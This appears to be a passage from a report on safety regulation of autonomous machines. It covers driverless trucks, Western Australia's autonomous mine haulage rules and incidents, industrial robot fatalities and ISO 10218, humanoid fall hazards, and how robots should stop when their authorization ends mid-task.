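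The observer's job differed from that of earlier safety drivers, though the two looked alike. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the company's explanation that observers monitored the trip and helped after a breakdown. They did not interact with the truck while it drove itself, and could have sat in any seat. So the person behind the wheel was not the operator and, on Aurora's account, was not a backup for the software either. A passing motorist could not have known this. An observer like Aurora's might satisfy a law requiring a person on board unless the law specified what that person must be able and ready to do.

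In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks made by another manufacturer, International, with nobody in the front seats. A member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the back on some trips, but the company says this person neither drives nor supervises. Its system had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. Aurora had claimed a perfect safety record when the total passed 250,000. That record is encouraging, but ordinary truck drivers would very probably have driven the same distance without a fatal crash too.

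The two states still differed widely in the autumn of 2026. Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that some of the autonomous trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver on board. Lockridge (2026) reported in August, in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, that Aurora and another developer, Kodiak, were among the first companies to receive permits to test heavy trucks in California. They have to start with a safety driver. Once they complete the stages, and if the rules survive the lawsuit, a truck could cross California at 65 miles an hour with no one in the cab, while a tractor moving at walking pace among pickers would still need an operator at the controls.

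## Driverless haul trucks in Western Australia's mines

Mining companies in Western Australia run haul trucks with nobody on board on sites where other people drive and walk, and the state's mine inspectors have accepted this. The trucks carry rock, often more than 200 tonnes at a time, from an excavator to a crusher or waste dump. In Mining Monthly's *Regulating automation*, Peter O'Loughlin, the state's senior mines inspector, recalls Rio Tinto phoning to ask what it should do to automate some of its trucks. "We decided on a risk-based approach," he said. The state has since become the world's largest user of autonomous haulage.

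A risk-based rule sets a level of safety and lets the company choose how to reach it. California's farm rule instead requires an operator at the controls, so running a machine without one breaks the rule even if the machine is safer that way. In Western Australia, companies could offer another safeguard in place of the operator, and they chose to control the ground the trucks drive on.

### How an autonomous haulage system works

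The system uses a digital map of the mine's roads, intersections, loading points and dumps. Each truck finds its position by satellite and follows a path on the map. When the control system assigns a truck a destination, it also gives the truck permission to occupy the stretch of road ahead, and no other autonomous truck can enter that stretch until the first has left it. Railway signals keep trains apart in much the same way. The method prevents collisions between autonomous trucks without requiring them to detect each other, as long as every truck is where the system has recorded it.

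Radar and laser scanners on the truck check for obstacles that are not on the map, such as a fallen rock or a person. Vehicles with drivers are harder to deal with because the control system can't make them wait, although it can hold back an autonomous truck to let one pass. Water carts, graders and pickups carry equipment that reports their position to the system, and a screen on board shows the driver the autonomous trucks' planned routes.

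Controllers watch the whole fleet from a control room, which may be far from the mine. Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region. Controllers supervise the trucks and don't steer them, but they have more power than the EU's Machinery Regulation gives a supervisor, because they can send a truck to a new destination as well as start and stop it.

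A truck can stop itself, and a controller can stop it from the control room. On many sites, people who enter the trucks' area also carry a radio button that halts the autonomous trucks around them. None of these stops is immediate. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck covers 11 metres a second. If it slows by 2 metres per second each second, a plausible rate for a heavy truck on a dry road, it needs 5.6 seconds and 31 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. A controller who takes five seconds to notice the problem and react adds 56 metres. A controller can usefully stop a truck heading for a flooded road, but only the truck's own detector is fast enough if someone steps out 40 metres ahead.

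### The code of practice

In September 2015, Western Australia's mining minister approved what Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* calls the world's first safety code for autonomous mining. The state's 1994 mining law did not specifically cover autonomous systems, according to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*. A working group of mining companies, equipment manufacturers and the state's mines department wrote the code, and its acknowledgements mention no union. Companies may use other methods that are at least as safe, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable.

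The central test in the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), is that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as could reasonably be expected of one with drivers, even when it loses communication with the control system. This is much fairer than Cal/OSHA's request for data that "conclusively demonstrates" safety, because it compares driverless trucks with the trucks they replace. But the code sets no injury rate, detection rate or number of test hours. Companies are to consider earlier incidents, equipment reliability, trials and staff competence. An inspector could therefore find that a company had planned carefully and still not know whether its trucks would hurt fewer people.

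Responsibility falls on two groups. "System builders", who design, supply or install the system, should set its performance specifications and tell the mining company which risks remain. The company should assess its site, train people, consult workers and report incidents. Reportable incidents include a truck failing to stop on command or starting before the "all clear", but not a truck failing to start.

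Following the hierarchy of controls, the code puts separation ahead of warnings and vigilance. It recommends keeping autonomous trucks away from staffed vehicles where possible, controlling entry to and exit from the autonomous area, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Planners also have to consider where to put fuel bays, workshops and lunch rooms, because people have a reason to enter the area if these are inside it. Everyone on site should learn to recognise a machine that is not operating as intended. Emergency crews should know how the system works before they enter, and may need an escort from the autonomous mining team.

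The code's list of possible risks includes the presence of passengers, observers and technicians aboard an operating autonomous vehicle. Western Australia's mines department considered people on board a hazard to manage, whereas California requires a person on a self-driving tractor as a protection.

The approach depends on the mining company controlling the roads, the gates and the training of everyone inside, conditions that few other workplaces share. A vineyard owner could fence off a block for the night but couldn't harvest it that way, and a company running driverless cars in Phoenix can't train every pedestrian.

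### The rules since 2022

New work health and safety laws took effect in Western Australia on 31 March 2022. The *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* put autonomous trucks in a category called "externally-controlled plant", which covers any machine whose operator is neither on it nor touching it, including remote-controlled machines. The definition does not treat the absence of an operator as a fault.

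The mine operator, meaning the company responsible for the mine, must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that such machines don't put people at risk. If someone controls them from a workplace outside the mine, the business running that workplace has a matching duty. This fills a gap, since the 2015 code does not apply to remote operations centres. The maximum fine for a company that breaches either duty is 35,000 Australian dollars, which is trivial for a large miner. But the Act under which the regulations were made has heavier penalties, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists industrial manslaughter among its new offences.

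The company must also write a plan for each principal hazard. For roads, the plan must address how externally controlled machines interact with other vehicles and with pedestrians, and record why the company adopted or rejected every control measure it considered. Any worker can ask to see the plan, because it forms part of the mine's safety management system. A grader driver should therefore be able to look up why there is no separate road for light vehicles. The EU's Machinery Regulation gives workers no comparable right to see the safety logs of an autonomous forklift.

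Employers must assess workers' competence before they start work, and retrain and reassess them whenever the systems or machines change. This duty applies to workers "at the mine", including controllers who work there. It is less clear whether it covers a controller in Perth, but the off-site business must still ensure safe control.

The timing of the regulator's check has changed too. The Department of Mines and Petroleum explained that, under the old law, a company could start mining only after the state mining engineer had approved its project management plan in writing. A company adding autonomous trucks to an existing mine had to submit an addendum, because this counted as a substantial change. The 2022 provisions on safety management systems do not require such approval. They forbid mining until the relevant parts of the system are in place, require a review at least every three years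 and whenever operations change, and let the regulator order revisions if the system is ineffective. Companies still have to notify the regulator of new operations and certain high-risk activities.

The code has not been updated to reflect current law. In February 2025, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, WorkSafe WA's page for the code, still described the code's aims in terms of the 1994 Act. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a government listing for businesses, presents the same code as a way to comply with current law. Companies can also use WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, whose page dates from August 2026, for traffic plans.

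Western Australia's requirement that plans be approved in advance evidently did not stop companies from automating while it was in force. Mines elsewhere in Australia come under other rules. Burns (2022), the chief inspector of the New South Wales mine regulator, explains in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* that each state regulates work health and safety itself. Most have adopted the same model law with minor amendments, and some, including New South Wales, have separate safety regulations for mining.

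### The water cart

In 2014, an autonomous truck and a water cart collided at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine owned by BHP. According to the regulator's report, WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller on the night shift told the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to reach an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver didn't know that the truck would turn. When he realised, he tried to get out of the way, but the vehicles collided and he had minor injuries.

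The truck's sensors detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometres an hour the truck could not stop in time. The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of what the truck was about to do. WorkSafe WA lists the company's inadequate process for planning and assigning roads as a contributing cause. Someone had released a new road in the software before anyone told the people who drove there.

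The cart driver could not see the intersection, and the system relied on him to notice it by checking a screen while driving in the dark. Marking the intersection first would have been simpler and more reliable.

A driver in the truck might have prevented this collision, because people usually look before turning across oncoming traffic and a water cart's headlights are easy to see at night. The accident is therefore a point in favour of having an operator on board. But a driver who misjudged the turn would have been in the collision himself, and the missing signs would have been dangerous for everyone else on that road.

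### Christmas Creek and Jimblebar in 2019

On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck hit a parked one at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Nobody was hurt. Lincoln Daily News' *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* cites a newspaper's unsourced report that the moving truck had backed into the other. *Not so autonomous*, an article in the mining press, attributes the collision to the loss of the wi-fi connection between the trucks and the company's control system.

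Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that any failure of the autonomous system was responsible, though CIO reported that the company was still investigating when she said this. If the wi-fi explanation is right, her denial holds only if the system is defined narrowly. Under the code, mining companies should check that the radios and wi-fi they supply meet the builder's safety requirements, and trucks should stay safe when communication fails. A truck that loses its link should stop. A parked truck is also large enough for any working scanner to detect, so a communication fault alone would not explain why the moving truck hit it.

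Five weeks later, on 16 March, two autonomous trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain. BHP said an unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. It gave their speeds as about 14 and 27 kilometres an hour. The regulator looked into both 2019 collisions.

The road surface failed in this case, and no form of stop authority could have helped once the truck was sliding. On a downhill road, brakes can slow a vehicle by at most about *g*(*μ* − *s*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *μ* is the grip between tyre and road, and *s* is the gradient. On a 10 per cent slope with a grip of 0.5, the truck can slow by about 3.9 metres per second each second. If wet clay reduces the grip to 0.1, braking cannot slow the truck at all. Even on level ground with that grip, a truck at 14 kilometres an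 hour slides for nearly 8 metres, which could take it into another lane. The permission system could not protect against this, because the truck slid out of the stretch of road it had permission to use.

The important decision came earlier, when someone could have slowed or halted the fleet. Stopping work in bad weather is the code's first example of a primary control. Drivers feel a truck begin to slide and warn each other by radio. A company that removes drivers needs another way to learn that the road has become slippery. BHP blamed a fast-moving weather system, which helps explain the accident, but such storms are common in the Pilbara in March.

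Neither accident in 2019 injured anyone, largely because no one was in the trucks. If the trucks had had drivers, at least two people would have been in the Jimblebar collision, although the drivers might have slowed down sooner.

### The people who still enter the zone

Controllers have duties besides monitoring. The controller in the 2014 accident was directing traffic, and the code lists other mistakes controllers can make, such as overriding an alarm or failing to update a survey plan. An error in the map affects every truck that uses the road, while a driver's mistake usually affects only one.

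The code sets no limit on the number of trucks per controller. Too many trucks would overload one person, and trucks in a mine tend to need help at the same time. Rain makes the whole mine slippery, and a network fault can stop dozens of trucks. A control room staffed for an average hour may therefore have too few people when mistakes are most dangerous. The regulations require companies to manage fatigue, and under the code they should assess how people respond to alarms and warnings. Companies could also publish the number of alarms per controller in their worst hours, which would be more informative than the average.

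Controllers can also put people at risk by restarting a truck. The code warns against restarting one remotely without knowing what is around it. A fitter who has walked up to a stopped truck is in much more danger from a restart than from the original fault.

The code calls for physical and virtual barriers around maintenance work and for tests before a truck returns to autonomous service. It treats an unexpected switch between manual and autonomous modes as a potentially reportable incident, even if nobody gets hurt. A fitter is exposed to risk for minutes or hours, rather than the whole shift a driver was, but works on foot within reach of the wheels.

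In July 2026, EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) announced that six retrofitted trucks were running without safety drivers at a gold mine near Kalgoorlie, on the day shift only. EACON, the supplier, described this as preparation for night work. Converted trucks add a complication because, if drivers take over the same trucks at dusk, the mine has to switch between driverless and manual operation twice a day. At each switch, people must check that the roads, the map and everyone's understanding of the rules agree.

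Staffed vehicles will remain a hazard as long as mines need water carts and graders. myosh, a safety-software company, summarises a WorkSafe review of collisions between heavy and light vehicles on the state's mines. Some were fatal, and they happened on haul roads, waste dumps and elsewhere. Automating the heavy vehicle usually removes the driver in less danger, since a haul truck can crush a pickup without its own driver getting hurt.

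### Output, cost and injuries

The companies' output figures are impressive but hard to interpret. According to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, the mining company Hancock Iron Ore and its supplier Epiroc report that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes over 12.1 million driverless kilometres. The first 100 million tonnes took over three years, and the latest 100 million took five months. But the system expanded in the meantime, so having more converted trucks may explain much of the increase. Measuring productivity would require figures for the tonnes moved per truck per hour, before and after conversion, over similar distances.

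Rio Tinto said in 2017 that each of its autonomous trucks had worked about 700 hours more in the previous year than its conventional trucks, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 per cent less per unit. Seven hundred hours is about 8 per cent of a year, a believable gain because autonomous trucks don't stop for meals or shift changes. However, the company chose the comparison, and it may have started by automating the pits best suited to the technology.

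Evidence on injuries is weaker. Gaines said in 2019 that Fortescue's autonomous trucks had "safely travelled" over 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. If that means they injured nobody, the approximation used for Monarch's tractors puts the true rate below about one injury per 8 million kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. This is a far stronger record than any Californian tractor company could offer. But it has to be compared with the injury rate of staffed trucks doing similar work, and, like Monarch's hours, it doesn't show how often people were nearby.

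It is also hard to tell what caused any improvement. A mine that automates its trucks usually gets controlled entry points, better traffic plans and closer monitoring of its roads at the same time, and some of these measures would also protect people in a mine with drivers. Separating their effect from that of automation would require data on injuries per hour at mines with drivers and equally strict traffic control, including injuries to fitters, water-cart drivers and other people on the ground.

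The benefit to the drivers themselves does not depend on such a study, but the effect on everyone else does.

### What happens to the drivers

The mining unions' main objection is the loss of jobs, which a good safety record does not address. Mines run day and night, so on a roster of 12-hour shifts with equal time on site and at home, each truck needs four drivers. Converting 78 trucks would remove about 312 driving posts, before allowing for leave or sickness. This figure is an estimate of the posts automation can eliminate at a mine like Roy Hill, not the number of people who lost their jobs there.

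Companies reply that they retrain workers for new roles. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, describes mines redefining jobs and preparing staff for more digital work. Mines do need controllers and technicians, but a company can retrain every driver it employs and still hire far fewer people over the next ten years. The union would then be right about the number of jobs even if nobody was dismissed. A proper answer would record how many drivers still worked for the company two years later, in which jobs and at what pay, and how many posts no longer existed for new applicants. Location also matters, since a job in a Perth control room is of little use to a driver who lives in the Pilbara and can't move.

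The 2015 code describes automation as "a commercial decision" based on expected gains in productivity, efficiency and safety, and says some existing skills may no longer be needed. Companies should consult workers about implementation and hazards, and the 2022 regulations legally require consultation on the mine's safety management system. Workers therefore have a say in how driverless trucks are used around them, but the company decides whether to buy the trucks.

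## Factory robots, stop buttons and humanoids

Western Australia's mines protect people from driverless trucks mainly by controlling who enters the roads. Factories took the same approach to industrial robots decades earlier. A typical factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor. It repeats a programmed movement and will hit anything in its way unless it has sensors. A fence keeps people out of its reach, which works well except when someone has a reason to go inside.

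### Two early deaths

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, aged 25, was working at a Ford plant in Michigan where machines fetched parts from storage racks. The inventory system had a fault, so he had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. Nobody found his body for half an hour. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the plant had a tagging procedure to protect people working around the robots, but nobody had taught it to Williams.

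Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the fence around the arm would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence. He then accidentally activated the arm in manual mode, and it crushed him. His colleagues could have stopped the arm by opening the fence, but they didn't know that.

Williams needed a safety procedure, but a procedure can't protect someone who has never heard of it. Urada's factory had a better safeguard, a fence, which is an engineering control, but it was low enough to climb. In 1984 an American die-casting operator made a similar mistake. He crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing the rail's interlocked gate, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had apparently thought that side was safe, although he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

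### Why people die inside the fence

The most careful American count is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which searched the federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots, which stay in one place while their parts move, were involved in 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power, and 24 people died during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

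These are all reasons to enter the robot's area when production has already stopped. A robot stopped by a jam may still have power and be waiting for a signal, which clearing the jam can supply. Layne describes one worker who accidentally tripped a light sensor and was then struck by a robotic platform, and another who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. The fence has almost eliminated exposure during normal production, so most of the remaining danger comes during the few minutes someone spends inside it.

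Maintenance appeared in 42 per cent of the cases in the first half of Layne's period and 73 per cent in the second. The increase may not be real, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. Deaths hardly changed, from 19 to 22, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed the same trend, the risk per robot fell a good deal.

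An earlier count by NIOSH, where Layne works, was higher, at 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Layne removed cases in which "robot" described only the victim's usual job, which may explain some of the difference. The census has no separate code for robots, so any total depends on keywords and judgement.

No later national count of deaths seems to exist. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), an overview last updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports made to federal OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, and the main injuries included finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke people's legs and feet. *Critical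 Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

The largest collection of American robot-related injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, including one for a death. Most were minor, and the annual number fell by 51 per cent over the period. The researchers suggest that better safety standards contributed, which is plausible, but they did not know how many robots Ohio had or how long people spent near them.

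They also classed three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", a category that covers tasks such as welding and material handling. It includes claims from 2001, before robots designed to work beside people were common, so the figure doesn't show that such robots cause most of the injuries. Reviewers could tell whether the robot had power in 724 claims, and it was off in 202 of them. Stop buttons don't prevent injuries such as back strains from loading robots or falls while working around them.

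### Fences, locks and modes

The fence is the outermost layer of protection. An interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate, so nobody has to remember to stop it. Designers can also address the reasons people go in. Section 1.3.7 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take the necessary steps to prevent moving parts from jamming. Where a jam is still likely, they must supply, when appropriate, the devices and tools to clear it safely. Many of the people whose deaths Layne studied were clearing jams or doing similar jobs, so these measures may prevent more deaths than a larger stop button would.

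When someone enters a robot's enclosure for maintenance, the energy must stay off. An open gate can't ensure this, because a colleague can close it. In the usual procedure, lockout/tagout, the worker switches off the supply, locks the switch with a personal padlock, attaches a tag and keeps the key. They also release stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and try to start the machine to check that it has no power. Layne recommends a complete shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work on traditional robots. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a company safety manual, applies lockout to maintenance and clearing jams inside a robot's enclosure.

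Lockout gives the person at risk an unusually strong form of control. They cannot steer the robot, but nobody else can start it while they have the key. Lockout still depends on workers choosing to use it, and a worker who expects to free a part in ten seconds may not want to spend five minutes locking out the line.

Some jobs, such as teaching the arm a new movement, need the power on. For work with a guard open or a protective device disabled, section 1.2.5 of the Machinery Regulation requires an operating mode that disables all other modes and moves the robot only while someone holds down a control. The mode must also reduce the risk, for instance by limiting speed, and prevent contact with a sensor from setting off a dangerous movement. If a manufacturer can't meet all these conditions, it must make the area safe in another way. A control that works only while someone holds it might have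 saved Urada, who started his robot by accident.

### Why the stop button is a backup

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time. Williams was hit from behind, and nobody else was there. A safeguard triggers a protective stop when, for example, a gate opens or something interrupts a light beam. Microsoft's manual requires every robot system to have both, with the emergency stop independent of the protective one.

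European law treats the emergency stop as a backup for this reason, and exempts some machines from having one. A manufacturer may leave it out if it would not reduce the risk, either because the machine would stop no sooner or because the button would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. A heavy wheel with no brake, for example, takes just as long to stop whichever switch cuts its power. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt. Section 2.2.1 already requires that they not create a danger by continuing to run after the operator lets go, so releasing a drill serves the same purpose as pressing an emergency stop.

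If a machine does need an emergency stop, the stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Freezing a robot arm that has pinned a worker against a bench would keep the worker trapped, so the regulation allows the stop to trigger other movements where necessary, such as backing the arm away. The button must stay engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it must only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it.

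Stop buttons are less useful on mobile robots, because a worker may have to chase the robot to press one. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* (2026), which describes a product from the switch maker IDEC, points out that workers cannot always reach a button or approach a moving machine. A wireless stop solves this, but as in the mines, someone could restart the machine remotely while a person is beside it. IDEC's system requires a manual reset before the machine runs again. The Machinery Regulation also restricts starting more than stopping. When a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls.

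### The distance a robot needs to stop

Some factories replace the fence with sensors, so that people can walk up to a working robot. In this method, called speed and separation monitoring, the robot measures its distance from the nearest person and slows or stops before the gap becomes smaller than the "protective separation distance". The calculation of this distance assumes that the person and the robot are moving straight towards each other.

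Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1.0. The sensors and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, is 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
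| Robot's movement during its reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | Given | 0.15 |
| Intrusion distance | Given | 0.20 |
| **Protective separation distance** | Sum | **1.09** |

The full formula also adds the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot, which this example leaves out. More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking.

If nothing stopped them, the worker and the robot would close a gap of 1.09 metres in about 0.4 seconds. That is too little time for a supervisor to see the problem and press a button, and the worker may be looking the other way. Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the required distance, because both keep moving. Even a quick reaction of one second would raise it to 3.69 metres. At that distance the worker could not hand the robot anything, and the company would have little reason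 to remove the fence.

Slowing the robot helps much more. If it moves at 0.25 metres a second and can stop in 0.1 seconds, the required distance is about 0.56 metres. A robot can therefore work fast while it is alone and slow down as somebody approaches. Mantis Robotics (2026) says that its MR-1 arm does this, and calls it the first high-speed industrial arm without a fence to be certified under the robot safety standards. At its top speed of 10 metres a second, and with the reaction time used above, the arm would travel a metre before it began to brake. This is more than its reach of 0.9 metres, so it must either react faster or slow down well before anyone is within reach.

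Mantis says that its safety functions meet "performance level d", a grade for safety-related controls that limits the probability of a function failing dangerously to less than one in a million per hour. Such a grade covers equipment faults but not a working sensor's failure to detect a worker behind a stack of boxes, so someone still has to check the sensor's view from every position the arm can take.

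### Limiting the force of a collision

If people must touch the robot during the work, a separation distance can't protect them. Designers instead limit the robot's power and force so that a collision causes no injury. The robot may be light and padded, with motors that stop when contact causes unexpected resistance.

How much force is safe depends on what touches the worker. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, is bearable when spread across a palm-sized pad. The same force applied through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre produces a pressure of 100 megapascals, a thousand times atmospheric pressure. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight robot with a screwdriver, a knife and other sharp tools on animal tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue, according to *A new integrated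 hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*.

A robot can also harm someone without touching them. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) criticizes the standards for concentrating on collisions and seldom addressing fear, stress or mental workload. The EU Machinery Regulation goes a little further. Section 1.3.7 requires designers to consider both the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working with the machine, but it sets no threshold for stress.

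### What changed in ISO 10218

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the complete installation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the third edition of Part 1 to replace the 2011 edition. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report.

The new edition spells out requirements for safety functions that the old one often left implicit. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it also divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements, specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. IDEC lists new clauses on normal stopping and a single point of control. The list of significant hazards grew from three pages to eight.

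The rules for robots that share a workspace with people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, which contained the separation method and the force limits. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition incorporates this document, and that most of the major improvements are in Part 2. A separate guide from IDEC notes that the standard has replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative applications", meaning applications that include at least one collaborative task. The change corrects the common mistake of judging safety by the robot arm alone. An arm with excellent force limits is still dangerous if a factory attaches a knife to it, so a safety assessment has to cover the tool, the workpiece and the task.

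ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 10218 is also a poor fit for robots that walk.

### Cutting the power to a humanoid

Cutting the power reliably stops a conventional robot arm, even if its software has crashed, because brakes hold its joints when the power goes off. A humanoid standing on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. Cutting its power is therefore not enough to make it safe, since it can fall on anyone next to it.

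Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kilograms). Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* (2026) describes the 4NE1, a 176-pound model from the German company Neura Robotics. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 700 joules, almost eight times the kinetic energy of the moving farm robots that Cal/OSHA's chief considered unlikely to injure bystanders.

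A fall also increases the required separation distance. Suppose a robot 1.7 metres tall takes a second to hit the floor and could land in any direction. With the other values from the arm example, a person would have to be about 3.8 metres away when the fault occurred, compared with 1.09 metres for the arm. The estimate is rough because the formula is meant for controlled stops, but it shows why an emergency stop that cuts the power could endanger people whom the moving robot would have missed.

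Engineers can instead have the robot freeze while still balancing, crouch, or sit down before it switches off. Neura's founder, David Reger, told Mint that if the 4NE1 detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. To judge this claim, a buyer would want to know how far from its feet the robot landed in repeated tests, including tests with a load in its hands. All these manoeuvres need working motors, software and some reserve power, any of which may have failed.

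Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* (2026) argues that humanoids should slow down, change route or pause in proportion to the danger, rather than go straight to a full emergency stop. That should reduce falls, but it would not prevent one when the battery fails. For flat factory floors, the hierarchy of controls suggests putting the arms on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. Legs are worth their extra risk only where the robot has to climb or step over something.

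The European Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine's energy supply to be cut once it has stopped (section 1.2.4.1), but accepts an operational stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop (section 1.2.4.2). Neither section clearly governs a humanoid's legs, which, like the forklift's wheels, come under the exemption for travelling. It is harder for a humanoid to meet the requirements that a machine be stable enough not to fall over in use and that a power failure not create a hazardous situation. A humanoid that topples when its battery fails seems to breach both, unless the manufacturer can keep everyone out of range or make the fall harmless.

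### The missing humanoid standard

BSI, the British standards body, lists three gaps in existing standards that a new one is meant to fill. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial settings. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

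The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and that she expected publication in about May 2028. By June 2026 ISO had a committee draft out for consultation, still an early stage. Part 2, on installing such robots in a workplace, will follow separately.

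The draft does not cover places open to the public or robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A humanoid driven by remote control would therefore be outside the standard, although it would fall just as hard as an autonomous one, and falling is the hazard that makes humanoids different.

DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026. But the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, about sixteen months before the planned publication. During that time manufacturers will have to show that their humanoids meet the law's general requirements without a standard written for such robots.

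Factories still make limited use of humanoids. Agility, a company in Oregon, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Manufacturers told Mint in mid-2026 that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. They probably do know of no one, but this is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids are at work and at least some of those are behind a barrier. The official statistics are too old to check the claim against, since Layne's count ends in 2017 and Ohio's in 2020. A useful record would include every fall and the number of hours people had spent close enough for a humanoid to fall on them.

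### When permission ends in the middle of a task

A robot may also have to stop when nothing is wrong with it and nobody is in danger, for example because a supervisor cancels the job, a work permit expires, or an engineer withdraws approval for the software it is running. Gill-Lakhowal's *Physical AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes these cases from faults and hazards, because an action can be safe but no longer authorized. A robot that has poured half a container of solvent cannot restore the previous state, as control software can when it cancels a computer transaction.

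A robot arm may be carrying a door towards a car body when its permission to move ends. If it releases the door, the door falls, and if it freezes, a heavy load stays in the air until someone works out how to get it down. Carrying the door back to the rack would be sensible, but that takes ten more seconds of movement, which is unauthorized unless the original permission covered the return.

Gill-Lakhowal argues that engineers should approve exit states in advance. The robot fitting the car door might return to the rack if permission ends during the first half of the movement, but finish fitting the door if the bolts have engaged. Companies may already have parts of such a plan. Valves have set positions for a failure, and the industrial standards PackML and ISA-88 define how packaging machines and batch processes move between states such as running, holding and stopped. He recommends checking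 whether these cover every point at which permission could end.

An approved exit shouldn't override the safety functions. If someone walks between the arm and the rack during its exit, the arm must stop, just as an autonomous forklift must brake even while following a supervisor's order. The two kinds of stop can conflict when a humanoid is carrying a box down a ramp. If permission is withdrawn, the robot should probably walk to level ground and put the box down. If a person is directly in front of it, it must halt immediately, which it may not be able to do without falling. The manufacturer has to solve that by limiting the robot's speed before it reaches the ramp.

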